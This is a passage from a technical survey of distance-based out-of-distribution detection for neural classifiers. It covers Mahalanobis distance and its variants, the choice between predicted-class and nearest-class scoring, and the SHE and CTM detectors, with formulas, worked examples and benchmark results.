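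where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The two distances then rank all inputs in the same order, so there is no point in trying both on unit-length features.

Mahalanobis distance measures deviations relative to the usual spread of the features. If the units are uncorrelated, it divides each squared deviation by that unit's variance $\sigma_j^2$ and adds up the results:

$$d_M^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{(h_j - q_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

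In a layer with two units, whose variances are 4 and 0.25, we can compare how far the points (8, 1) and (5, 2.5) are from a prototype at (5, 1).

| Distance from (5, 1) | To (8, 1) | To (5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Euclidean | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cosine | 0.003 | 0.035 |
| Squared Mahalanobis | 2.25 | 9 |

The point (8, 1) is farther from the prototype in Euclidean distance, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations away, in a unit that varies widely. The other point is 3 standard deviations away in a unit that normally varies little, so it is more likely to be out-of-distribution. Cosine distance gives the same ranking here only because (8, 1) happens to point in nearly the same direction as the prototype.

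The full matrix also takes correlations into account. Suppose the two units have a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (7, 1.5) and (7, 0.5) are each one standard deviation from the mean in both units, so both would have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2 if the units were uncorrelated. With the correlation, the squared distance is 1.1 for (7, 1.5), because both units are above their means, and 10 for (7, 0.5), because one is above its mean and the other is below.

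Mahalanobis distance relies on a stronger assumption in return. If the detector uses one covariance matrix for all classes, each class's activations should scatter around their prototype with roughly the same shape and spread.

### Whether L1 copes better with many dimensions

A common argument for L1 distance is that it reduces distance concentration. As the number of dimensions grows, the distances between random points become more alike, which makes "near" and "far" less meaningful. *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse* (Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban, 2020) traces the argument to a 2001 paper by Aggarwal and co-authors, which recommended L1 distance, or even powers below 1.

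The effect is easy to calculate for points whose coordinates are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The L1 distance between two such points has a mean of $D/3$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{D/18}$, so its relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about $0.71/\sqrt{D}$. For Euclidean distance the relative spread is about $0.59/\sqrt{D}$. With 512 dimensions, the relative spreads are 3.1% for L1 and 2.6% for Euclidean distance. L1 distance concentrates less, but its relative spread is only about 1.2 times as large, and this ratio stays the same as $D$ grows.

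Mirkes and colleagues confirmed the advantage in simulations, then tested whether it improved classification. They classified the data in 37 two-class problems, with between 4 and 5,000 attributes, by a vote of the 11 nearest neighbours. L1 often ranked first among eight distances. However, when they corrected for the number of comparisons, L1, Euclidean distance and a version with power 0.5 did not differ significantly on any of nine combinations of data scaling and quality measure. Pairwise tests without that correction slightly favoured L1 over Euclidean distance in most cases. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025) describes the question as a long-standing controversy that experiments alone could not settle. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) extends the concentration result to cosine distance, so switching to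 cosine does not avoid the problem.

These results are about nearest-neighbour search and random points, so they bear only indirectly on OOD detection. Concentration may matter less here because the theorems typically assume independent coordinates, whereas a trained network's features are strongly correlated and mostly vary in a few directions. Concentration can also help a detector, because if ID inputs all lie at nearly the same distance from their prototype, a small shift in an OOD input's distance stands out. If $D$ independent units each deviate slightly more than usual, the total shift grows in proportion to $D$, while the random variation grows only with $\sqrt{D}$.

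L1 distance is a reasonable choice for spike counts because it is less sensitive to extreme values than Euclidean distance and matches prototypes built from medians. The number of dimensions is only a weak reason to use it. When features have very different variances, whether to rescale them probably matters much more than whether to use L1 or Euclidean distance.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the standard Mahalanobis detector for neural networks. It uses one prototype per class, the class mean, and one tied covariance matrix, meaning a matrix shared by all classes. For $N$ training inputs, of which $N_c$ have label $c$,

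$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top.$$

The OOD score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s(x) = \min_c\,\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big).$$

Lee and colleagues justify this with a link between Gaussian distributions and softmax. Suppose the features of class $c$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and tied covariance $\Sigma$, and a share $\beta_c$ of all inputs belongs to that class. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class for an input with features $h$:

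$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{\beta_c\, p(h \mid c)}{\sum_k \beta_k\, p(h \mid k)}.$$

The logarithm of the Gaussian density, apart from a constant, is

$$-\tfrac12 (h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) = -\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

The term $-\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ is the same for every class because the covariance is tied, so it cancels between the numerator and the denominator. What remains is exactly a softmax over logits that are linear in $h$:

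$$l_c = w_c^\top h + b_c, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c.$$

A neural classifier's last layer has this form, and Lee and colleagues infer that its features "might" also be Gaussian with a tied covariance. The hedge is necessary because the converse does not follow. Linear logits are compatible with many other distributions. For example, suppose a single unit's spike count $k$ follows a Poisson distribution with a different average rate $\lambda_c$ for each class. Then

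$$\log p(k \mid c) = k\log\lambda_c - \lambda_c - \log k!,$$

and the last term cancels because it is the same for every class. The logits are again linear in $k$, although the counts are not Gaussian and their variance, which equals $\lambda_c$, differs between classes.

More generally, multiplying all the class densities by the same function of $h$ and renormalizing them does not change the form of the classifier. Training on labels therefore constrains that function only weakly. But an OOD detector depends on it, because the function determines how common a feature vector is overall.

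Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as the softmax classifier. This is good evidence that the class means represent their classes well, but it doesn't show that the features around them are Gaussian. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) call the tied covariance, a single matrix shared by all classes, implausible. A softmax classifier separates classes largely by angle, so each class's features tend to stretch outwards from the origin in a different direction, and no single covariance matrix describes them all well.

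The original detector had two further components. The first, input perturbation, resembles the step in ODIN. The detector finds the nearest class mean and shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the distance to it:

$$\hat x = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\Big(\nabla_x\, \big(h(x)-\hat\mu_{\hat c}\big)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_{\hat c}\big)\Big).$$

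The detector then scores the shifted image. It also uses a layer ensemble, computing a separate score at the end of each block of layers from that block's own means and covariance, then taking a weighted sum of the scores. The weights come from a logistic regression trained to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution examples.

Lee and colleagues measured what each component contributed on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD.

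| Detector | OOD inputs detected at 95% ID acceptance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.47% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| With input perturbation | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| With layer ensemble | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| With both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

The two additions cut FPR95 from about 45% to under 4%. The plain distance did worse than ODIN, so most of the headline result came from the additions. Lee and colleagues tuned the additions' parameters, $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights, on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they used for testing.

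They also tried tuning without any OOD images, using adversarial examples (ID images with small changes designed to fool the network) instead. The detection rate then fell from 96.4% to 75.8% for the network trained on CIFAR-10, and from 91.9% to 41.9% for the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-100. The method still usually did better than ODIN tuned in the same way. For CIFAR-10, 75.8% is a fairer estimate than 96.4% of what an operator could expect. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because later work has mostly moved to the plain score on the last hidden layer, as Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++*.

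### Which directions carry the signal

If the Gaussian assumption is doubtful, the distance must work for some other reason. Kamoi and Kobayashi looked for it by splitting the distance into separate directions. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are perpendicular directions along which the features vary independently of one another in the sense of having zero correlation, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along each. Then

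$$d_M^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\big(u_i^\top(h-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

A direction with a small variance gets a large weight. Each direction contributes exactly 1 on average over the training inputs, so directions in which the features barely vary count as much as the others.

In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a few of the 512 directions explained almost all of the variance. A simple classifier that used only the first nine had an accuracy of 94.1%, the same as with all 512. One that used only the other 503 had an accuracy of 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. But the 503 worked better than the first nine for detecting house numbers as out-of-distribution inputs.

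| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 89.33% |
| Mahalanobis, all directions | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, first 9 directions | 88.09% |
| Mahalanobis, directions 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Mahalanobis to one overall mean | 93.92% |

Directions that were almost useless for classification thus provided the whole advantage over Euclidean distance. In the last row, a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels did just as well as the distance to the nearest of ten class means. At least on this test, the improvement came from using the covariance matrix, and giving each class its own prototype made no difference.

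House numbers are far OOD for CIFAR-10, and near-OOD images behave differently. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) repeated this kind of analysis with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. The OOD images deviated more than the ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but the two sets deviated by similar amounts in the remaining directions. Those remaining directions added so much to the total distance that they obscured the difference in the first 120.

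If the features are Gaussian with 512 dimensions, an ID input's squared distance to its own class mean follows a chi-square distribution with mean 512 and standard deviation 32. This distribution can also supply a detection threshold. An anomaly of 4 standard deviations in one direction is large for that direction, but it adds only about 16 to the squared distance, which is half the standard deviation of the total.

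### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a second distance that ignores the classes. They fit one Gaussian to all the training features together, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and define

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) - (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0).$$

The OOD score is the smallest value over the classes. Apart from a constant and a factor of $-\tfrac12$, each value is the log of the ratio of the features' likelihood under the Gaussian for class $c$ to their likelihood under the overall Gaussian.

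In a direction where all the class means coincide, the variance within a class equals the overall variance, so the two distances cancel. In a direction that separates the classes, the overall variance is much larger than the variance within a class, so subtracting the second distance removes little of the deviation from the class mean. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, where only one direction distinguished ID from OOD inputs, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 83% to 100%.

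Their results on real data depended on how the network had been trained.

| ID against OOD | Network | Plain | Relative | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Image network, trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Genetic sequences | Small network, trained from scratch | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CLIP, no fine-tuning | 83.6% | 91.2% | – |
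| Requests sorted by intent | BERT, no fine-tuning | 75.5% | 92.0% | – |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Requests sorted by intent | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

All figures are AUROCs. CLIP, a model of images and text, and BERT, a language model, learned general features from large datasets before being used for these tasks. These features contain a lot that is irrelevant to the classes at hand, and the relative distance removes much of it. Fine-tuning on the ID classes seems to remove it too, and the plain distance then did as well or slightly better. On the genetic sequences, however, the relative distance still did much better after fine-tuning (72.0% against 55.9%). *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) found the same pattern across many vision models trained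 or tested on ImageNet. The relative distance helped in most cases, and it helped most when the model had not been fine-tuned.

The plain distance can also become worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as training continues. On the genetic sequences, its AUROC fell from 66.2% early in training to 53.1% at the end, even though the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance's AUROC improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

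The relative distance is weak on far OOD inputs because its subtraction cancels the score in directions of little use to the classifier. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that these directions revealed far OOD inputs. Müller and Hein's results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fit this explanation. The relative distance lowered FPR95 from 75.5% to 64.6% on near OOD inputs but raised it from 32.2% to 61.2% on far OOD inputs. It is therefore better suited to near OOD inputs than to use as a general replacement for the original distance.

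Another option is to change the covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting the matrix cut the plain distance's average FPR95 from 73.3% to 62.5% over four near-OOD tests with CIFAR networks, and also improved detection with the relative distance.

### Mahalanobis++ and the length of the feature vector

Müller and Hein tested two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of OOD photographs cleaned of any that show ImageNet classes. SwinV2-B classified ImageNet images with 87.1% accuracy, and its plain Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 58.2%. A vision transformer (ViT) had a lower accuracy, 84.5%, but also a much lower FPR95, 31.3%. Müller and Hein attribute the gap in FPR95 to the distance's two assumptions, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share a covariance matrix.

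They tested the first assumption by looking at the norm of the feature vectors, meaning their Euclidean length. For a Gaussian, the squared norm has a mean of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|_2^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu\|_2^2,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. SwinV2-B has 1,024 features, and vectors drawn from the Gaussians fitted to it all had norms close to this value. The norms of the real features varied much more, both between classes and within them, and their distribution had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a Gaussian produces. The ViT's norms behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

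To test the second assumption, Müller and Hein compared each class's variance with the shared variance in every direction and averaged the squared relative differences. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT. The square roots of these averages give a typical difference between a class's variance and the shared variance of about 51% and 22%, respectively.

Using a shared variance distorts the score when some classes are more spread out than others. Suppose class A has a variance of 1 in some direction, class B has a variance of 9, and the two are equally common, so the shared variance is 5. A deviation of 4 from either prototype then counts as 1.8 standard deviations. Measured with each class's own variance, it is 4 standard deviations for class A, which is unusual enough to flag, but only 1.3 for class B, which is ordinary. The detector therefore accepts too many inputs near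 class A and rejects too many that belong to class B.

In SwinV2-B, the OOD score was closely linked to the norm of the feature vector. Inputs with long vectors got high scores, and inputs with short ones got low scores even if they were OOD. Müller and Hein confirmed this by multiplying the features of only the OOD images by a constant. Doubling the features made every OOD image detectable, while halving them made the detector accept every one as ID. The detector also accepted a feature vector of all zeros.

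The last result seems paradoxical, because a vector of zeros is not typical of any class, but the number of directions explains it. A training vector deviates a little from its class mean in each of this network's 1,024 directions, so its squared distance to that mean averages 1,024. Shrinking a vector towards zero removes these small deviations and leaves only the distance between zero and the nearest class mean, which in SwinV2-B was evidently below the threshold.

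Black or other single-coloured images produce weak activations in most of these networks, so the detector accepts them although a person would easily reject them. On a set of 17 kinds of synthetic image, the plain distance had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 10 kinds with SwinV2 and on 14 kinds with a CLIP-based ViT. Flagging all short feature vectors doesn't solve the problem, because natural OOD photographs often had longer vectors than ID ones.

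The fix, which Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++, is to scale every feature vector to length 1 before doing anything else:

$$\hat h(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|_2}.$$

The detector computes the class means and the tied covariance from the scaled training features and scales each new input in the same way. The rest of the method is unchanged, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that there is nothing to tune. In SwinV2-B, scaling reduced the variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12, brought the features closer to a Gaussian and greatly weakened the link between norm and score. It also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. At the usual threshold, the wrongly flagged ID images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after.

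Müller and Hein tested the fix on 44 ImageNet models with NINCO and four other OOD datasets. The table gives FPR95 for some of the models.

| Model | NINCO, plain | NINCO, scaled | Five datasets, plain | Five datasets, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ViT, original fine-tuning | 31.3% | 35.7% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT, different fine-tuning | 69.8% | 45.9% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
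| ResNet-50 | 69.9% | 61.0% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 98.3% | 59.6% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| Average of 44 models | 53.8% | 42.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Over the five datasets, scaling improved 41 of the 44 models. It helped the relative distance less, lowering that average from 41.8% to 38.9%. On NINCO, scaling brought SwinV2-B to 31.3%, the same as the ViT before scaling, but made the ViT worse. The second ViT in the table started from the same pre-trained weights as the first, but its developers fine-tuned it with a different learning rate and different image alterations. It classified ImageNet slightly more accurately (85.1%), but its norms varied far more and its plain detector was much worse. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the plain distance will work on a classifier.

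Scaling discards activation strength, which can help detect unfamiliar images because they may activate the late layers only weakly. On the ordinary ResNet-50, scaling lowered FPR95 on near OOD from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on far OOD from 32.2% to 43.0%. Cosine distance to class means also discards activation strength, and it lacks the benefit of a covariance matrix.

Janiak and colleagues treat scaling as a matter of degree. They divide each vector by a power of its norm,

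$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\|h\|_2^{\beta}},$$

so that $\beta = 0$ gives the plain distance and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. With $\beta = 0.5$, vectors of length 10 and 40 become vectors of length 3.2 and 6.3, which reduces the ratio between them from 4 to 2. The best value varied with the model and the dataset. They choose it without any OOD data by minimising the product of two quantities measured on ID features: the number of directions in which the features vary locally, and how steeply the variances within classes fall from the largest to the smallest. They report that this usually beat both fixed settings.

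Full scaling is the sensible default for a Mahalanobis detector on a large pre-trained model because it often helped and adds little computation. The plain distance may be better if the norms of the ID features vary little, as in the first ViT, so the norms are worth plotting first.

### Storage, computation and data

All four distances require the prototypes, which contain $C \times D$ numbers in total for $C$ classes with one prototype each. The table shows what else each distance requires and gives figures for an ImageNet model with 1,000 classes and 1,024 features. One step of work is roughly one multiplication and one addition.

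| Distance | Numbers stored besides the prototypes | Steps per input |
|---|---|---|
| L1, Euclidean or cosine | None | 1.0 million |
| Mahalanobis, variances only | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| Mahalanobis, tied covariance | 1.0 million | 2.1 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 2.1 million | 3.1 million |
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | 1.05 billion | 1.05 billion |

The figure of 2.1 million steps for the tied covariance depends on a shortcut. Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after a fixed linear transformation that gives every direction a variance of 1, so the designer can transform the prototypes in advance and the detector has to transform only the new input. Applying the formula separately to each class would take $C \times D^2$ steps, about a billion. A few million steps are negligible compared with running a large network, and scaling to unit length adds only about two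 thousand.

Input perturbation takes far more computation than calculating any of these distances. For each layer in the ensemble, Lee and colleagues' algorithm computes the gradient of the distance with respect to the pixels, then runs the altered image through the network again.

The amount of data is the more serious constraint. A mean needs few examples, but a covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, and the distance uses its inverse, which magnifies errors in the directions with the least variance. Pooling the classes to estimate one tied matrix makes this manageable, though the tied matrix still has no inverse with fewer than $D + C$ training vectors. In CIFAR-100, 25 images from each of the 100 classes give 2,500 vectors for the tied matrix, but a separate matrix for each class would have only 25, which is far too few.

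Even 2,500 vectors are too few to estimate the covariance well. Suppose the true variance is 1 in each of $D = 512$ directions. A standard result on random matrices implies that the smallest variance in the estimated matrix will be about $(1-\sqrt{D/n})^2$, where $n = N - C$. For $n = 2{,}400$ this is 0.29, so the detector gives deviations in that direction about 3.5 times the correct weight. With all 50,000 training images, the weight is only about 24% too high. A small sample is therefore enough for building prototypes, but a designer who uses Mahalanobis distance should estimate the covariance from as much of the training set as possible.

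If a unit never responds to the training images, its variance is zero and the covariance matrix has no inverse, however many images there are. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) scales the feature vectors to unit length and then adds a small constant, 0.00001, to every diagonal entry of the matrix. Unit-length vectors with 512 features have an average variance of at most 0.002 per feature, so the constant hardly affects typical directions but limits the weight of those with the least variance.

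When there is too little data even for a tied matrix, the designer can keep only the variances and ignore the correlations. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) uses such a diagonal matrix, shared by all classes, in the feature-based part of its detector. A diagonal matrix needs only one variance per unit, which a few hundred examples can estimate reasonably well, and it still corrects for differences in scale between units, as with the points (8, 1) and (5, 2.5).

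## Choosing which classes to compare with

A detector can score an input by its distance to the nearest prototype of any class (the nearest-class rule) or to the nearest prototype of the class the network predicts (the predicted-class rule). The two rules give different scores only when the nearest prototype belongs to a class the network did not predict, but those inputs include many of the network's mistakes and some out-of-distribution inputs.

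### How the two scores are related

Let $P_c$ be the set of prototypes of class $c$ and $\hat y$ the predicted class. The two scores are

$$s_{\text{pred}}(x) = \min_{q \in P_{\hat y}} d\big(h(x), q\big), \qquad s_{\text{near}}(x) = \min_{c}\,\min_{q \in P_c} d\big(h(x), q\big).$$

Whichever distance the detector uses, the predicted-class score is never smaller than the nearest-class score. The nearest-class rule searches every prototype in $P_{\hat y}$ and others besides, and adding candidates can't raise a minimum. The two scores are equal unless another class has a prototype closer than any in $P_{\hat y}$, in which case the predicted-class score is strictly larger.

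In the earlier two-unit example, class A has one prototype at (5,1) and class B has two, at (1,6) and (5,10). Suppose the network predicts A when $x - y > -3$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two units' activations, and B otherwise. The L1 distances for three inputs are as follows.

| Input | Prediction | Distance to A | Distance to B | Predicted-class score | Nearest-class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
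| (5,3) | A | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| (3,5) | A | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| (3,8) | B | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a threshold of 3.5, both rules accept (5,3) and flag (3,8). The predicted-class rule also flags (3,5), but the nearest-class rule accepts it.

At a shared threshold, the predicted-class rule catches at least as many OOD inputs as the nearest-class rule and raises at least as many false alarms. But a designer would normally set a separate threshold for each rule, and then either rule can be the better detector. Suppose each threshold must accept at least 95% of ID inputs. The network misclassifies 6% of ID inputs, which all land at (3,5), and the rest score at most 3.5 under both rules. A threshold of 3.5 is high enough for the nearest-class rule. With the predicted-class rule, it accepts only 94% of ID inputs, so the designer has to raise it to 6, and the rule then accepts an OOD input at (3,8).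 If the network misclassifies only 2% of ID inputs, 3.5 is high enough for both rules, and the predicted-class rule is better because it also catches OOD inputs that land at (3,5).

*Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) gives an exact identity for this trade-off. The paper studies detectors that move an input's features towards a class before scoring it, but the identity holds for any change of score. It covers all pairs of one ID input and one OOD input. A change of score corrects a pair if it moves the two inputs from the wrong order to the right one, and spoils a pair if it does the opposite. If no pair has tied scores, the change in AUROC equals the share of pairs corrected minus the share spoiled. Switching to the nearest-class rule lowers the scores of many misclassified ID inputs, which corrects pairs, but also lowers the scores of OOD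 inputs like the one at (3,5), which spoils pairs.

Wang and Xiao also prove that if a new score reverses the order of even two inputs, AUROC falls for some choice of ID and OOD data. Therefore, neither rule can be best for every network and every kind of OOD input.

### What a disagreement means

If the network labels an input as class A but the nearest prototype belongs to class B, the input may be a misclassified member of B. It could also be an unusual member of A that no prototype represents well, or an OOD input that lies between the classes.

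The second explanation is more common than one might expect. In *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ngoc-Hieu, Hung-Quang and colleagues (2023) took a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and assigned each test image to the class whose mean feature vector was at the smallest angle to the image's own. Accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 75.1% for the network's own predictions. The network and the nearest mean must have disagreed on at least 3.4% of ID images, and when only one of them was right, it was more often the network. On CIFAR-10 the two accuracies differed by only 0.1 points.

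Disagreement between the label and the nearest prototype is weak evidence of an OOD input when such inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the two disagree for half of the OOD inputs and 4% of the ID inputs. That gives 50 disagreements on OOD inputs and 396 on ID inputs, so only 11% of the disagreements are on OOD inputs.

The distance to the other class helps to distinguish misclassified inputs from OOD ones. An input is more likely to be misclassified if it is as close to a prototype of B as ordinary members of B are, and more likely to be OOD if it is unusually far from B as well. In the example, all of B's training vectors lie within 1 of a prototype, so an input at distance 3 isn't typical of B. The nearest-class rule accepts (3,5) only because a threshold of 3.5 is very loose for that class.

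The better rule depends partly on what the alarm is for. An operator who will act on the label needs to know whether the input resembles other members of that class, and the predicted-class rule measures this directly. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, use this rule for a system that recognises road users and might label a deer as a car. They compare an input's logits with the mean logits of the most probable class only, by cosine or by Mahalanobis distance. If a truck is labelled "car", the usual OOD measures count the resulting alarm as false, but it may still be useful to the driving system.

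The nearest-class rule is better for finding unfamiliar inputs whether or not the predicted label is right, for example when collecting pictures of new classes for the next round of training. It also depends less on the classifier's accuracy. The choice of rule matters less in a network close to neural collapse, because the class it predicts is usually the one with the nearest mean.

### SHE: one stored pattern for the predicted class

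Simplified Hopfield energy (SHE) is a predicted-class detector with one prototype per class. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2023) derived it from Hopfield networks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on In-Distribution Data Patterns Memorization...*. A Hopfield network is a model of memory that stores a set of patterns and assigns low energy to inputs that resemble them. People usually use it to retrieve a stored pattern from an incomplete or noisy version. *Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that retrieval always ends at some stored pattern, even for an OOD input, much as a classifier always returns one of its labels. SHE avoids this by using only the energy, without retrieval.

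The unsimplified version, Hopfield energy (HE), stores the penultimate-layer features $h_1, \dots, h_N$ of the training inputs in each class. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sets out both scores and the link between them. With the sign reversed so that a higher score is more suspicious, the HE score is

$$s_{\text{HE}}(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\!\big(\beta\, h_i^\top h(x)\big),$$

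where the sum runs over the stored patterns of the predicted class. The constant $\beta$ controls how much the best matches dominate. When $\beta$ is large, the score depends almost entirely on the stored pattern with the largest inner product, which makes HE resemble a nearest-neighbour detector.

SHE is the opposite limit. Dividing the sum by $N$ changes every score by the same constant if the classes are equally large. For small $\beta$, $\exp(\beta z)$ is approximately $1 + \beta z$, so the average of the exponentials is about $1 + \beta \bar z$, and its logarithm is about $\beta \bar z$. The $\beta$ then cancels, leaving the average inner product:

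$$s_{\text{SHE}}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^\top h(x) = -\,m_{\hat y}^\top h(x),$$

where $m_{\hat y}$ is the mean of the stored patterns. The detector thus needs one vector per class and has no settings to tune. The simplification seems to cost little. In a rerun on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an average FPR95 of 30.8% for HE and 31.7% for SHE over six OOD datasets, with AUROCs of 92.4% and 92.6%.

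However, an inner product grows with the length of the feature vector, so it is not a distance. If a class mean is (5,1), its inner product with an input at (5,1) is 26, but with an input at (10,2) it is 52. SHE therefore scores the second input as more typical of the class than the mean itself. This helps when unfamiliar inputs activate the last layers weakly, but SHE can easily accept an OOD input with strong activations.

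Implementations of SHE differ in which training inputs they average and which classes they compare a new input with. Zhang, Fu and colleagues describe each class's pattern as an average over the training samples in that class. In the pytorch-ood library, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.she* drops misclassified training inputs before averaging, then compares each new input with its predicted class. The oodeel library's version, described in *SHE (Simplified Hopfield Energy) method*, takes the largest inner product over all classes, which makes it a nearest-class detector. Published SHE results may therefore come from different detectors.

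In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured SHE alongside the plain Mahalanobis detector. These are the AUROCs on near OOD.

| Trained on | SHE | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 58.7% |
| ImageNet-200 (200 of the ImageNet classes) | 80.2% | 61.9% |
| ImageNet | 73.8% | 55.4% |

SHE was much better on the three datasets with many classes. On far OOD for ImageNet, its AUROC was 90.9%, against 74.3% for Mahalanobis. Its advantage depends on the network. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports average far-OOD FPR95s of 41.5% for SHE and 62.9% for Mahalanobis on a ResNet-50, but 27.1% and 30.0% on a vision transformer. These comparisons predate or omit scaling features to unit length, which has since made Mahalanobis detectors much stronger, so SHE is now mainly a baseline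 that needs little compute.

### Class typical matching: the smallest angle to any class mean

Class typical matching (CTM), the method that Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues propose, uses the nearest-class rule and ignores the length of the feature vector. With $\mu_c$ the mean feature vector of class $c$, the OOD score is

$$s_{\text{CTM}}(x) = 1 - \max_c \cos\big(\mu_c, h(x)\big).$$

The idea comes from rewriting the logit of class $c$ in terms of the angle between the features and the class's weight vector $w_c$:

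$$l_c = \|w_c\|\,\|h\|\cos(w_c, h) + b_c.$$

For a given input, $\|h\|$ is the same for every class, and $\|w_c\|$ and $b_c$ don't depend on the input, so most of the information about the class is in the cosine. An OOD input can still get a high logit if its feature vector has a large norm or if the class has a large weight vector or bias. Keeping only the cosine removes these effects, and replacing $w_c$ with the class mean compares the input with typical features of the class.

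CTM averages the features of all the training inputs in a class, including those the network misclassifies. As Wang and Xiao describe it, the method averages the vectors first and then scales the mean to length 1, so inputs with longer feature vectors have more effect on the prototype's direction. If a class has two training vectors, (10,0) and (0,1), their mean is (5,0.5), which points within 6 degrees of the longer vector. Prototype Fusion scales every vector before averaging, so its prototype would lie at 45 degrees to both.

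The detector can perform much better with class means than with weights. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues report an AUROC of 89.1% with class means and 75.0% with weights. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 96.4% and 94.4%. In a later comparison, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use the name CTM for the version with weights, so their "CTM" results don't show how well class means would have done.

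Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose someone adjusts the last layer's weights to make the network less certain about a typical member of class $k$. If the same adjustment also makes it less certain about a new input, the network treats the two as similar. They measure this similarity by comparing the gradients for the two inputs, taking the mean $\mu_k$ of the new input's predicted class as the typical member. When the network is almost certain about $\mu_k$, the result is

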